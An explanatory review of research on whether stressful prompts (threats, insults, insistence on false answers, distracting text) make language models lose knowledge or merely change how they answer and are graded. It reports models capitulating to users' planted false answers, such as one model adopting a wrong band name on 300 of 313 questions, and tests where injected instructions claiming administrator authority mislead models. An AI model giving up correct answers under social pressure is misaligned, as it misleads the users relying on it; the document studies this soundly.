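# Whether stressful prompts make language models lose knowledge or only change how they answer

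## What it would mean for a prompt to make a model know less

The wording of a prompt affects how often a large language model answers correctly. A stress prompt adds text that raises the pressure or difficulty of a task without changing the correct answer. Examples include a threat, an insult, a deadline, a user's insistence on something false, or a page of irrelevant material. The natural comparison is a neutral prompt, which poses the same task at a similar length without the stress. A lower score under the stress prompt has several possible causes, only some of which concern what the model knows.

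Suppose a user asks a model which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model correctly answers Oasis. The user replies that the band was the Stone Roses, repeats this more forcefully, and adds that a music historian has confirmed it. When the user asks again, the model answers the Stone Roses.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, ran exchanges of this kind on 1,500 factual questions. They pressed a model only on questions it had answered correctly in two different wordings, and they counted a failure only when it explicitly adopted the wrong answer they had planted. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small open model from Meta, answered 313 questions correctly in both wordings, then adopted the planted answer on 300 of them. Giving up a correct answer after pressure that brings no new evidence is called capitulation. Whether it makes sense to say that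 the model knew only 13 of the 313 answers after the pressure depends on where a model stores what it has learned.

### Weights, context and activations

During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Whatever the model has learned about Oasis is stored in these weights. The developer normally freezes them when training ends, so every conversation uses the same weights.

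To produce an answer, the system splits the conversation so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a feedforward step transforms the result using further weights. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

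The user's objection enters this process as more tokens, which change the activations and, through them, the probabilities, but not the weights. The probability of "Oasis" might fall from 0.9 after the bare question to 0.2 after three rounds of contradiction (the figures are invented). If the user asks again in a fresh context, a new conversation without the stressful text, the model computes its answer from the same weights and the same input as before the objections. A stressful prompt therefore cannot damage stored knowledge, meaning what the weights allow the model to produce under at least some prompt.

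There are exceptions. A developer may later train a model on logged conversations, and then the quarrel about Oasis could alter the weights of the next version. A product may also save a note from the conversation as a "memory" and insert it into later prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged but carries part of the old conversation into the new one. Researchers who test a model over the internet also cannot be sure that the provider uses the same weights for every request. Dutta and colleagues treated the hosted models they tested as separate test conditions because the providers control changes to the weights.

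Fixed weights prove less than they seem to, though. *Learning without training* (2025) derives a formula under which a context acts on a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, as if it had edited the weights. Let W be the weight matrix at the start of a feedforward step, *a* the activation vector that reaches it without the context, and *a* + *d* the vector that reaches it with the context. The context turns W*a* into W(*a* + *d*). The same result follows without any context if one replaces W by W + ΔW, where

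ΔW = (W*d*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Multiplying ΔW by *a* gives W*d*, which is exactly the missing part. ΔW has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector, and it is the smallest edit that supplies the missing part. Blocks in which part of the signal bypasses the layer need an additional vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to current architectures. In its tests on a Gemma 3 and a Falcon model, the edited model generated the same tokens without the context as the original model did with the context.

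A stress prompt doesn't change the model's stored weights, so the implied edit and any damage from it cannot outlast the conversation. But while the prompt is present, it can in principle impair the model as much as a real edit of this form would.

### Four explanations of a lower score

Accessible knowledge is what a model can produce or compute in a given context. Unlike stored knowledge, it can shrink during a conversation. One explanation for a lower score is that accessible knowledge has shrunk. In that case, the fact about Oasis is still in the weights, but the pressure in the context keeps the model from retrieving it.

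Stored and accessible knowledge come apart even when nobody applies pressure. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, from whom the Oasis question comes, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and put every question to 13 models eight times. If *c* of the responses to a question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is

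g(q) = c / (c + i).

On their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the surrounding Wikipedia passage without the answer. It *knows* the fact only if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two of which reverse the relation (for example, from the club to Oasis instead of from Oasis to the club). The strongest models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could write a reasoning trace before their final answer.

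Recall failed most often on obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Plain rewording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. Calderon and colleagues used no stress prompts, so their results don't show whether threats or contradiction can block retrieval. They do show that a model can store a fact and fail to produce it when asked an ordinary question, and that the failure depends on more than how the question is worded.

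Under one of their two definitions, a model knows an answer if it succeeds in at least one context, so pressure cannot take that knowledge away, since the other contexts remain. The other definition requires success in every context. If a hostile conversation counts as a context, the model that gave way about Oasis never knew the answer. A prompt therefore doesn't make a model know less under either definition. The phrase makes sense only as a claim about what knowledge the model can access in a particular context.

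A second explanation is that the model could have produced the correct answer but gave another. In this case the prompt has changed the model's response strategy, meaning whether it answers, refuses, hedges, agrees with the user or takes a shortcut. Dutta and colleagues took 126 conversations in which a model had adopted the planted answer, kept the full history, and asked the question again with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The model answered correctly in 68 cases. The pressure was still in the context, so it had not put those answers beyond reach. However, the instruction itself may have helped the model retrieve them, in which case access had failed and then returned. We can't tell from the replies alone which explanation is right.

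Of the other 58 replies, only 20 endorsed the planted answer, 36 abstained or hedged, and two gave some other answer. A test that counts correct answers treats all 58 as the same failure, although withholding an answer is different from asserting a false one. A model may decline because it cannot retrieve the fact. It may also decline because a conversation full of disagreement makes a cautious reply more probable, which is the third explanation and is compatible with full access to the answer.

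Finally, a marker may reject a correct answer. Pressure can change an answer's presentation, meaning its layout, wording, length or the position of the final answer. Strict marking scores answers by exact match, a text pattern or the likelihood a model assigns to option labels such as A or B. In semantic marking, a person or a judge model decides whether the content is right. Of eight answers from one model that Dutta and colleagues' strict grader rejected, three gave the accepted answer (Tyra Banks, Ulugh Beg, Venus) in a sentence instead of as the bare name the grader required. A looser text search would have wrongly accepted another reply, which mentioned Ramadi but gave Iraq as its answer.

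Semantic marking can also mislead. Calderon and colleagues used a judge model that could label a response correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", which includes refusals. Their formula for g(q) leaves out the last two labels. This was reasonable in their study, where such responses made up less than 5% of the total, but it could hide the effect of a stressful prompt. If a model gave six correct and two incorrect responses under a neutral prompt, and three correct, one incorrect and four refusals under threat, g(q) would be 0.75 both times, even though the number of correct responses had halved.

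Within one test, each of these explanations can hold for a different share of the questions. Dutta and colleagues define factual accessibility as producing an accepted answer under a specified question, history, serving condition and grading rule. Anyone can measure this, but the definition counts refusals, capitulations and marking errors alike as lost access. The narrower sense of accessible knowledge used above distinguishes them, but applying it requires more than one test.

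### Availability, competence and performance

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s. A person who hears a long list of words can repeat only some of them afterwards. The rest may have left memory, or they may still be there but the person cannot find them. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information that has left memory unavailable, and information that is there but can't be found available but inaccessible. They designed an experiment in which conditions differed only at recall.

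Tulving and Pearlstone played lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the records of 929 of them. A category name preceded each word or small group of words, as in "weapons—bomb, cannon". Half the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half wrote them on sheets that listed the category names. On the list with 48 words from 48 categories, students who saw the category names recalled about 35 words, and those who didn't recalled about 16. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so the difference had to arise at retrieval. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that what is available in memory cannot be inferred from what is accessible.

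They also checked whether the category names had just helped students guess. On one 24-word list, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words each than students without them. Guessing by free association to the category would have made about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7 correct words. Experiments that try to recover a model's lost answer with a better prompt need the same check, because the prompt may supply part of the answer.

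The design suits language models even better than it suits students, because a researcher can run identical weights with and without the stressful text. Human recall also varies from one test to the next. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list once and took three recall tests in a row; they recalled only about half of the words on all three. Models that sample their answers vary too, so a single failure under a stress prompt may be chance.

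The analogy is imperfect because Tulving and Pearlstone's students were trying to recall as many words as they could, so a missing word pointed to a failure of memory. A model arguing with a user may give the user's answer for reasons unrelated to retrieval. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) drew a broader distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. He argued that limited memory, distraction and shifts of attention all affect performance, so slips of the tongue do not show that a speaker doesn't know the rule.

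*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction between performance and competence to artificial systems, mainly programs that classify images. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Their poor motor control hides what they understand. Similarly, an image classifier can answer only from a fixed list of labels, which makes it less absurd that it calls a pattern of noise a "crossword puzzle". People who have to choose from such labels agree with the classifier more often than chance would predict. Strict grading imposes a similar limit on a language model when it marks a correct answer wrong because of its form.

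An investigator could misuse this distinction to dismiss any failure as superficial by blaming it on an unnamed constraint. To prevent this, Firestone proposes naming the constraint, removing it and testing again. For example, researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which made it more likely that the capacity itself was missing. Similarly, if a model still fails after an investigator removes the pressure, allows free wording and grades the answers on content, missing knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation than the stress prompt.

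### Three kinds of stress prompt

The likely explanation depends on what the added text contains. Some stress prompts raise emotional intensity through threats, insults, urgency or pleading, as in "answer correctly or I will shut you down." That sentence contains no information about who played at the Boardwalk. Social pressure toward a wrong answer does contain such information, or appears to, because it suggests the Stone Roses as a candidate answer. Distracting or heavy input, such as three pages on the history of Manchester nightclubs before the question, makes the relevant material harder to pick out without any threat or argument.

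A result for one kind of stressful prompt may therefore not hold for another. A model can capitulate only when someone has proposed an answer, so high rates of capitulation imply little about threats that don't propose one. If those threats lower a score, the errors must have another cause, perhaps refusals or the model treating the exchange as a different task, such as calming an angry user. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to that last possibility. With the model, input and output format held fixed, changing the instructions shifted the labels models chose, the evidence they used and the way they tied answers to support, though the instructions were calm. For heavy input, the paper cites earlier findings that irrelevant context distracts models and that models use information less reliably when its position changes. Impaired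 retrieval or reasoning is a more plausible explanation for those effects than deference.

Results vary even among prompts of the same kind. When Dutta and colleagues replaced a standard contradiction with twelve other scripts by two writers, the average rate at which models gave in fell by 13 points for one model, 22 for another and 29 for a third. The result of an experiment with a single hostile script therefore depends on the script as much as on the model.

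Many real prompts combine pressure with a false claim. "You are useless, everyone knows it was the Stone Roses" contains both an insult and a false claim, and either could cause a wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues compared social pressure with a bare assertion of the same false answer. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B gave the false answer about 14 points more often under social pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and two other models showed no reliable difference. Much of the apparent effect of pressure may come from the presence of a wrong answer in the prompt. Researchers can separate the two effects only if they also test the false claim without the pressure.

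## Checking that the stress prompt really lowers the score

A lower score under a stress prompt is worth explaining only if the stress caused it. The score may instead have dropped by chance, or because the added text made the prompt longer or changed what counted as a correct answer. Several published effects of threats and emotion shrink or disappear when researchers account for these possibilities.

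### Matching the neutral prompt

Many experiments compare the stress prompt with the question alone. Putting "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" in front of a question makes the prompt longer as well as hostile. The neutral prompt should therefore contain harmless text of about the same length in the same position, and give the same instructions on how to answer.

Those instructions can lower scores more than a threat does. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested 11 models on 291 tasks, most of which required a model to recognise an unanswerable question or find an error in a draft solution. Kumar wrote 30 threats of, for example, shutdown or replacement, and 30 harmless messages of nearly equal length (averaging 327 and 331 characters). In some conditions, the prompt also ordered the model to answer every question and not to refuse, or gave a similar order suited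 to the task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 79% on the bare tasks and 49% with a threat and the order together. Comparing only these two conditions doesn't separate the effect of the threat from that of the order. Without the order, threats left all 11 models within 3 points of their scores with neutral text. With the order and a harmless message, V4 Pro scored 70%, so the order lowered its score by about 9 points without a threat, and adding the threat lowered it by another 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead scored higher with the threat, rising from 58% with the order and a harmless message to 68% with the order and a threat. Kumar concludes that the order is the main cause of the collapse. That fits the results for threats on their own, but in V4 Pro the combination lowered the score far more than the order did without a threat.

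The order also changed the task by forbidding the model to decline, which was the right response to unanswerable questions. V4 Pro's score on those questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, though it kept its accuracy on answerable ones. A stress prompt has to leave the correct answer unchanged and permitted. Otherwise, a lower score may only mean that the model followed instructions.

### Varying the wording and measuring the noise

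A single threat may contain a phrase that confuses a model for reasons unrelated to its hostility, so each level of stress needs several wordings. The question should stay the same word for word, because an angry rewrite may also be less clear. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tried both adding emotion to a problem and rewriting it, using school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. When they inserted a short sentence expressing one of six emotions before, within or after the problem, the largest fall from the baseline across four models was 1.8 points. When they paraphrased the problem instead, the version meant to express surprise lowered every model's score by 6.6 to 7.8 points. The paraphrase may have made the arithmetic harder to follow, in which case the extra loss has little to do with emotion.

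Unclear wording can lower a score even when the prompt has no emotional content. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) found in *From Canonical to Complex* that GPT-4o answered 52% of 33 thermodynamics questions correctly in their original wording and 40% after moderate edits made them less clear without changing the physics or the correct option.

Sampling adds noise even when the wording stays the same. To measure this noise, Geißler and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 33 questions under 17 prompts and ran each prompt three times. The standard deviation between runs of the same prompt was 5 percentage points. An average of three runs then has a standard error of 5/√3, or about 3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4, so a gap of less than 8 points between two prompts could easily be chance. The best and worst prompts were 18 points apart (54% and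 36%), so wording did affect the score, but many of the differences between prompts were too small to distinguish from noise.

An early result on rudeness shows why score differences need checking. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference of two questions. A longer paper with the same title (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) averaged ten runs of a 50-question test and found 82.6% for very rude prompts and 82.2% for very polite ones. On 570 other questions, the figures were 81.2% and 81.0%.

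More runs reduce only the noise from sampling answers. To find out whether a drop would also appear on new questions, an investigator needs many questions and has to compare the answers to each one. Let *N* be the number of questions, *b* the number that the model gets right only under the neutral prompt, and *c* the number it gets right only under the stress prompt. The change in score and its approximate standard error are

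change = (c − b) / N

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions with and without the stress prompt. If 40 right answers become wrong under stress and 15 wrong answers become right, the score falls by 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, so the drop is probably real. If 140 become wrong and 115 become right, the score also falls by 5 points, but the standard error is 3.2 and the drop could be chance. Counting both kinds of change also shows whether many answers changed even when the average stayed steady.

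Some answers will change even if the investigator runs the neutral prompt twice, and it helps to know how many. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, put 15 opinion questions to GPT-4.1 in nine styles and had the same model rate how closely each answer matched its answer to the original wording. Answers to aggressive prompts averaged 3.39 out of 5, but answers to polite prompts averaged almost as low, at 3.50. They give no rating for two answers to identical prompts, so much of the apparent change may be ordinary variation.

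### Leaving room for the score to fall

A model that is already guessing can't do much worse under stress. Guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, so a baseline of 27% leaves almost no room for a drop. A baseline near 100% can also hide damage, because the model may favor the right answers to easy questions by such a wide margin that moderate damage doesn't change any answers.

Dobariya and Kumar's results show this clearly. On their 50-question test, GPT-5-nano scored between 99.2% and 99.6% in every tone, and they noted that more advanced models seemed unaffected by tone. On the 570 harder questions, the same model scored 82.4% with a neutral prompt and 71.2% with a threat. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the easy test included rude prompts but no threats. But very rude prompts also lowered GPT-5-nano's score on the harder test by about 4 points, while they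 had no effect on the easy one.

### StressPrompt and the inverted U

The Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology holds that people perform best under moderate stress, so a graph of performance against stress is shaped like an upside-down U. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claimed in the AAAI 2025 paper *StressPrompt* that language models follow the same law.

Shen and colleagues wrote 100 prompts based on four psychological theories of stress, including one about the balance between a job's demands and the worker's control over it. Twenty people rated every prompt from 1 (minimal stress) to 10 (maximal stress), and the rounded average became the prompt's stress level. The raters agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then put each prompt in the system message, which normally holds a developer's standing instructions, and ran seven open models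 on ten benchmarks. Their main baseline was the message "you are a helpful assistant".

This design's strengths are that it uses many wordings and relies on human ratings to determine how stressful each one is. Shen and colleagues reported that moderate stress improved performance on most tasks and high stress reduced it. Their example was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whose score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 0.04% at stress level 1 to 2.93% at level 6.

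The table below gives some of their results for this model and for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten. GPQA has graduate-level science questions with four options, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of a text. The ± figures are standard deviations between prompts of the same level, not between repeated runs, because Shen and colleagues set the models to always choose the most probable token.

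| Model and benchmark | Chance | Baseline | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 25 | 35.07 | 27.50 ± 4.76 | 56.02 ± 4.07 | 53.02 ± 7.72 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 25 | 25.91 | 25.72 ± 0.73 | 27.35 ± 0.32 | 25.47 ± 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Pro | about 10 | 11.35 | 11.38 ± 0.05 | 11.46 ± 0.17 | 11.35 ± 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | about 0 | 0.32 | 0.04 ± 0.09 | 1.24 ± 0.83 | 1.07 ± 0.92 |
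| Llama-3-8B, IFEval | – | 78.54 | 77.31 ± 1.50 | 76.95 ± 1.82 | 77.60 ± 0.90 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 25 | 70.29 | 69.84 ± 0.21 | 69.96 ± 0.23 | 70.05 ± 0.13 |

At stress level 10, Llama's MMLU score was 18 points above the baseline, and the model did worst with the calmest prompts, at levels 1 to 3. The only evidence that high stress hurts performance is the drop from 56.02 at level 5 to 53.02 at level 10. If each level had ten prompts (the real numbers varied), the standard error of this difference would be √(4.07²/10 + 7.72²/10), or about 2.8 points, so the 3-point drop could easily come from the choice of prompts.

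Wording also mattered within a level. At level 3 the average score was 29.06 with a standard deviation of 10.88, although people had rated these prompts as about equally stressful. Most of that spread must come from something other than perceived stress.

Several of the other Llama results are too low to show whether stress reduces them. Llama's GPQA scores never get more than 2.4 points above chance, though they rise and then fall as the stress level increases. Its MATH scores stay below 3%. Phi-3-mini's baseline on MMLU was high enough for a drop to show, but its average score varied by less than a quarter of a point across all ten levels.

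### A measurement problem is the likelier explanation

Llama's baseline scores are suspiciously low. Meta reported 68.4% on MMLU for this model, almost twice the 35.07% that Shen and colleagues measured. Meta put five worked examples in the prompt, which can account for some of the gap. But Phi-3-mini scored 70% in the same set-up as Llama, close to the 69% that Microsoft reported, so the set-up does not lower every model's score this much. On MATH, Meta reported 30% and Shen and colleagues measured 0.32%, though they appear to have used a version that keeps only the hardest problems.

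They ran the benchmarks with the default settings of a standard program, lm_eval. For MMLU, this program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. It counts the most probable letter as the answer, without having the model write one. This works well if the model is about to name a letter. But if the model is about to write "Let's look at each option", all four letters have low probabilities, and their ranking may have little to do with the question.

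The MMLU-Pro results suggest that something like this happened. Llama scored 11.35% with both baseline prompts and at levels 8, 9 and 10, where the standard deviation between prompts was 0.00. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a model that was reasoning about them would be very unlikely to get the same number right under dozens of different prompts. A model that always assigned the highest probability to the same letter would score the percentage of questions for which that letter was correct, however stressful the prompt.

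The rise on MMLU may have a similar cause. The more stressful prompts may have made Llama more likely to answer immediately with a letter, so that the program could detect knowledge it had missed under the calmer prompts. This would explain why the score rose from near chance towards Meta's published figure, while IFEval, which grades written text, hardly moved. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. Llama's scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, also rose and fell, from 34.0 at level 1 to 42.1 at level 5 and 40.2 at level 10. A real effect of the prompts on reasoning could also produce that pattern. Counting how often the model chose each letter at each level would be a quick check, but marking free-form answers by their content would be a better one.

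Shen and colleagues also looked for stress inside the models by recording the activations that each stress prompt produced. They used principal component analysis to find the direction *v* along which these activations varied most, and called it the stress vector. The stress score of an activation vector *h* is its projection onto *v*, *h* · *v*. In the deeper layers, prompts that people had rated as highly stressful separated from those rated as calm.

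This shows that the models represent the two groups of prompts differently, which is expected because they can distinguish calm text from alarming text. The same method would probably separate prompts about cooking from prompts about football. Because Shen and colleagues computed the vector from the stress prompts, it may also reflect their topic, length or vocabulary. They did not test whether adding the vector to a model's activations or removing it changed the answers, so the analysis gives no evidence that this internal difference affected performance.

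### Threats, emotion and tone in later experiments

Later experiments with better baselines generally find small effects. Besides their arithmetic test, Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the emotion on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They tested six emotions on three models, opening the prompt with a sentence such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" or "I am extremely afraid". Accuracy stayed close to the baseline, and stronger wording did not consistently lower it. Accuracy was also nearly the same whether four graduate students or GPT-4o had written the sentences. Results varied more on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and feelings, perhaps because an emotional sentence is more relevant to such questions.

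Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, obtained similar results with GPT-4o mini. They wrote 17 prompts and had the model generate another 415, expressing anger, joy, insecurity or encouragement at intensities from 1 to 10. On factual questions, the changes ranged from −0.1% to +2.2% of the baseline score. The baseline contained no emotional additions, but its score still varied between conditions from 0.89 to 0.93, which is a larger range than any of the effects. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests. They report accuracy by emotion but not by intensity, so their figures can't show whether extreme anger does more harm than mild annoyance.

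*Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School, 2025) tested threats and offers of a tip on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Neither generally had a significant effect on the overall score, though prompts did change results on individual questions.

Dobariya and Kumar found the largest effects of a threat in a 570-question test covering every MMLU subject. They ran four inexpensive models ten times in seven tones. The table shows each model's average accuracy in three of those tones.

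| Model | Neutral | Threat | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 64.2 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 71.2 | 78.1 |

The neutral prompt was only the question, so these comparisons don't control for length. The flattering prompts can partly make up for this because they are also several sentences long. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score more than the threat did, which suggests that this model is sensitive to any extra text or strong emotion rather than to threats specifically. GPT-5-nano lost about 4 points with flattery and 11 with a threat, so length alone is unlikely to explain its drop under threat.

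Some of the statistics support broader conclusions than others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dobariya and Kumar compared average scores over ten runs of the same questions. The gain of 1.3 points was statistically significant, so it would probably recur on those 570 questions, but not necessarily on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in every run, so they compared its results question by question instead. The threat caused a net loss of 38 correct answers, far more than chance would predict.

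Even if the score reliably drops, we can't tell from the score alone what the model did. Dobariya and Kumar's program extracted a letter from each response and checked it against the correct one. If GPT-5-nano sometimes refused, or replied to the threat and ignored the question, those responses would have lowered its score just as wrong letters did. Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that the model treats hostile prompts as possible attacks and diverts some of its reasoning to safety checks.

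The evidence is weaker for rudeness. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave 1,446 questions on six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, ten times in each of three tones, and compared the tones question by question. Very rude prompts significantly reduced accuracy for the GPT and Llama models on some humanities subjects, but the effect largely lost significance when they pooled subjects. Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones make 54 comparisons possible. If tone made no difference, two or three of these would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

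### When the highest level asks a different question

An experiment with levels of severity can show a sudden collapse for another reason. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered 100 GSM8K problems to produce 4,473 test questions in seven families, each with five levels. Six families leave the correct answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the problem.

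Golsefid defines a model's collapse point in a family as the lowest level *k* at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems:

collapse point = min { k : acc(Lₖ) < 0.8 × acc(L₀) }.

Averaged over all families, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 0.98 on the original problems to 0.65 at level 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.94 to 0.46. Most of the loss came at the last level, so the graph suggests that accuracy holds up under moderate stress and then drops sharply.

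However, the five levels of the unanswerable family are different kinds of question, not increasing amounts of stress. At level 1 the problem lacks necessary information, and the four models recognised this 92–95% of the time. At level 5 the problem contains an impossible premise, which three of the models recognised only 7–8% of the time. Otherwise they did the arithmetic and gave a number. Golsefid attributes the fall at level 5 to these impossible-premise questions.

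The results for separate families support that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash never reached its collapse point on paraphrase, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or padding, so its accuracy on each stayed above 0.75. The two remaining families make up only 22% of the test, but at least 38% of the level 5 questions must have come from them for overall accuracy at that level to be 0.46, even if the model got all of those questions wrong. The average therefore fell partly because the mix of questions changed. Using the same questions at every level and plotting unanswerable ones separately would avoid this.

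Conflicting instructions are the exception, because they lower scores while leaving the problem and its answer intact. At level 2 the added text hints at a wrong operation, and at level 5 it claims an administrator's authority. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, phi4-mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at level 5. Golsefid's padding questions are a rough control for length. On a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to heavily altered questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.93 with padding and 0.74 with conflicting instructions, so longer prompts don't explain its errors. GPT-4o mini scored 0.65 with padding and 0.69 with conflicting instructions, so extra text lowered its accuracy at least as much as a direct attempt to mislead it.

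## Re-marking the answers to find format and scoring errors

Even a reliable drop in score may come from the marking rather than from the model's answers. This is easy to check, because an investigator who saved the responses can re-mark most of them without rerunning the model. This check should come before any test of knowledge, since there is no failure of retrieval or reasoning to explain if a program rejected a correct answer.

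### How correct answers lose marks

An automatic marker usually extracts a final answer from the response and compares it with a reference answer. The comparison can fail when it depends on exact words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give an example from NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about long stories. The usual score there is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word of two matches, so P, R and F1 are all 0.5. The model gets half marks for a correct answer.

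Test programs also limit the length of a response in tokens, so a response can be cut off before it gives the answer. Suppose a model has correctly written that the short sides of a right-angled triangle are 5 and 12, but reaches the limit before writing the third side, 13. A program that takes the last number in the text as the answer will record 12 and mark the response wrong.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a marker that falls back on the last number in a response to mark answers to 100 competition mathematics problems. In one condition, the model had to write its working and answer in JSON, a format of labelled fields that other programs can read. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, hit the limit of 2,048 tokens on 49 problems and got 45 of them wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the model's score rose from 52.5% to 84.0%. Fan reports that the marker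 always extracted an answer, but a marker that accepts any last number will hardly ever fail to do so, even when a response has been cut off. Re-marking can't recover an answer that the model never wrote, so the investigator has to generate those responses again with a higher limit.

Option-label scoring, the method behind the doubtful StressPrompt results, can fail when the reply doesn't begin with an option letter. For example, one of Hua and colleagues' prompts asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose A has a probability of 0.004 as the first token and C has 0.003 (invented figures). The program records A, even if the model would have written "I have chosen option C".

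### How much the marking method matters

Hua and colleagues measured how much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from errors like these. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used twelve prompt templates that kept the questions the same but varied the instructions, option labels or requested reply format. The models always output the most probable token, so random sampling didn't add to the variation.

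Strict marking compared the likelihoods of the options on the three multiple-choice benchmarks, and extracted and matched the written answer on NarrativeQA and the MATH benchmark. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no strict marker. For semantic marking, Hua and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response matched the reference answer.

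On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under strict marking ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge model marked the answers, accuracy averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. With the worst template, Gemma 2 did no better than guessing when scored by option likelihoods, but its written answers to the same questions were about 90% correct. An investigator who happened to pair the best template with the neutral prompt and the worst with the threat could have reported a 65-point drop in accuracy.

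The models' ranking also became steadier. Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under each template and computed the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the order never changes. The table compares the two marking methods on the same models. The last column comes from a separate check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates.

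| Benchmark | Models ranked | Correlation, strict | Correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 closed | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | – | 0.81 | 88% |

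Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of strict marking. The evidence is strong for average scores on ARC-Challenge, and a second judge model, GPT-4o mini, gave almost identical results. But on multiple-choice questions, their comparison changes how the model answers as well as how it is marked. Option-label scoring takes the model's first step as its answer, whereas the judge reads a full reply, which may contain some reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better answers.

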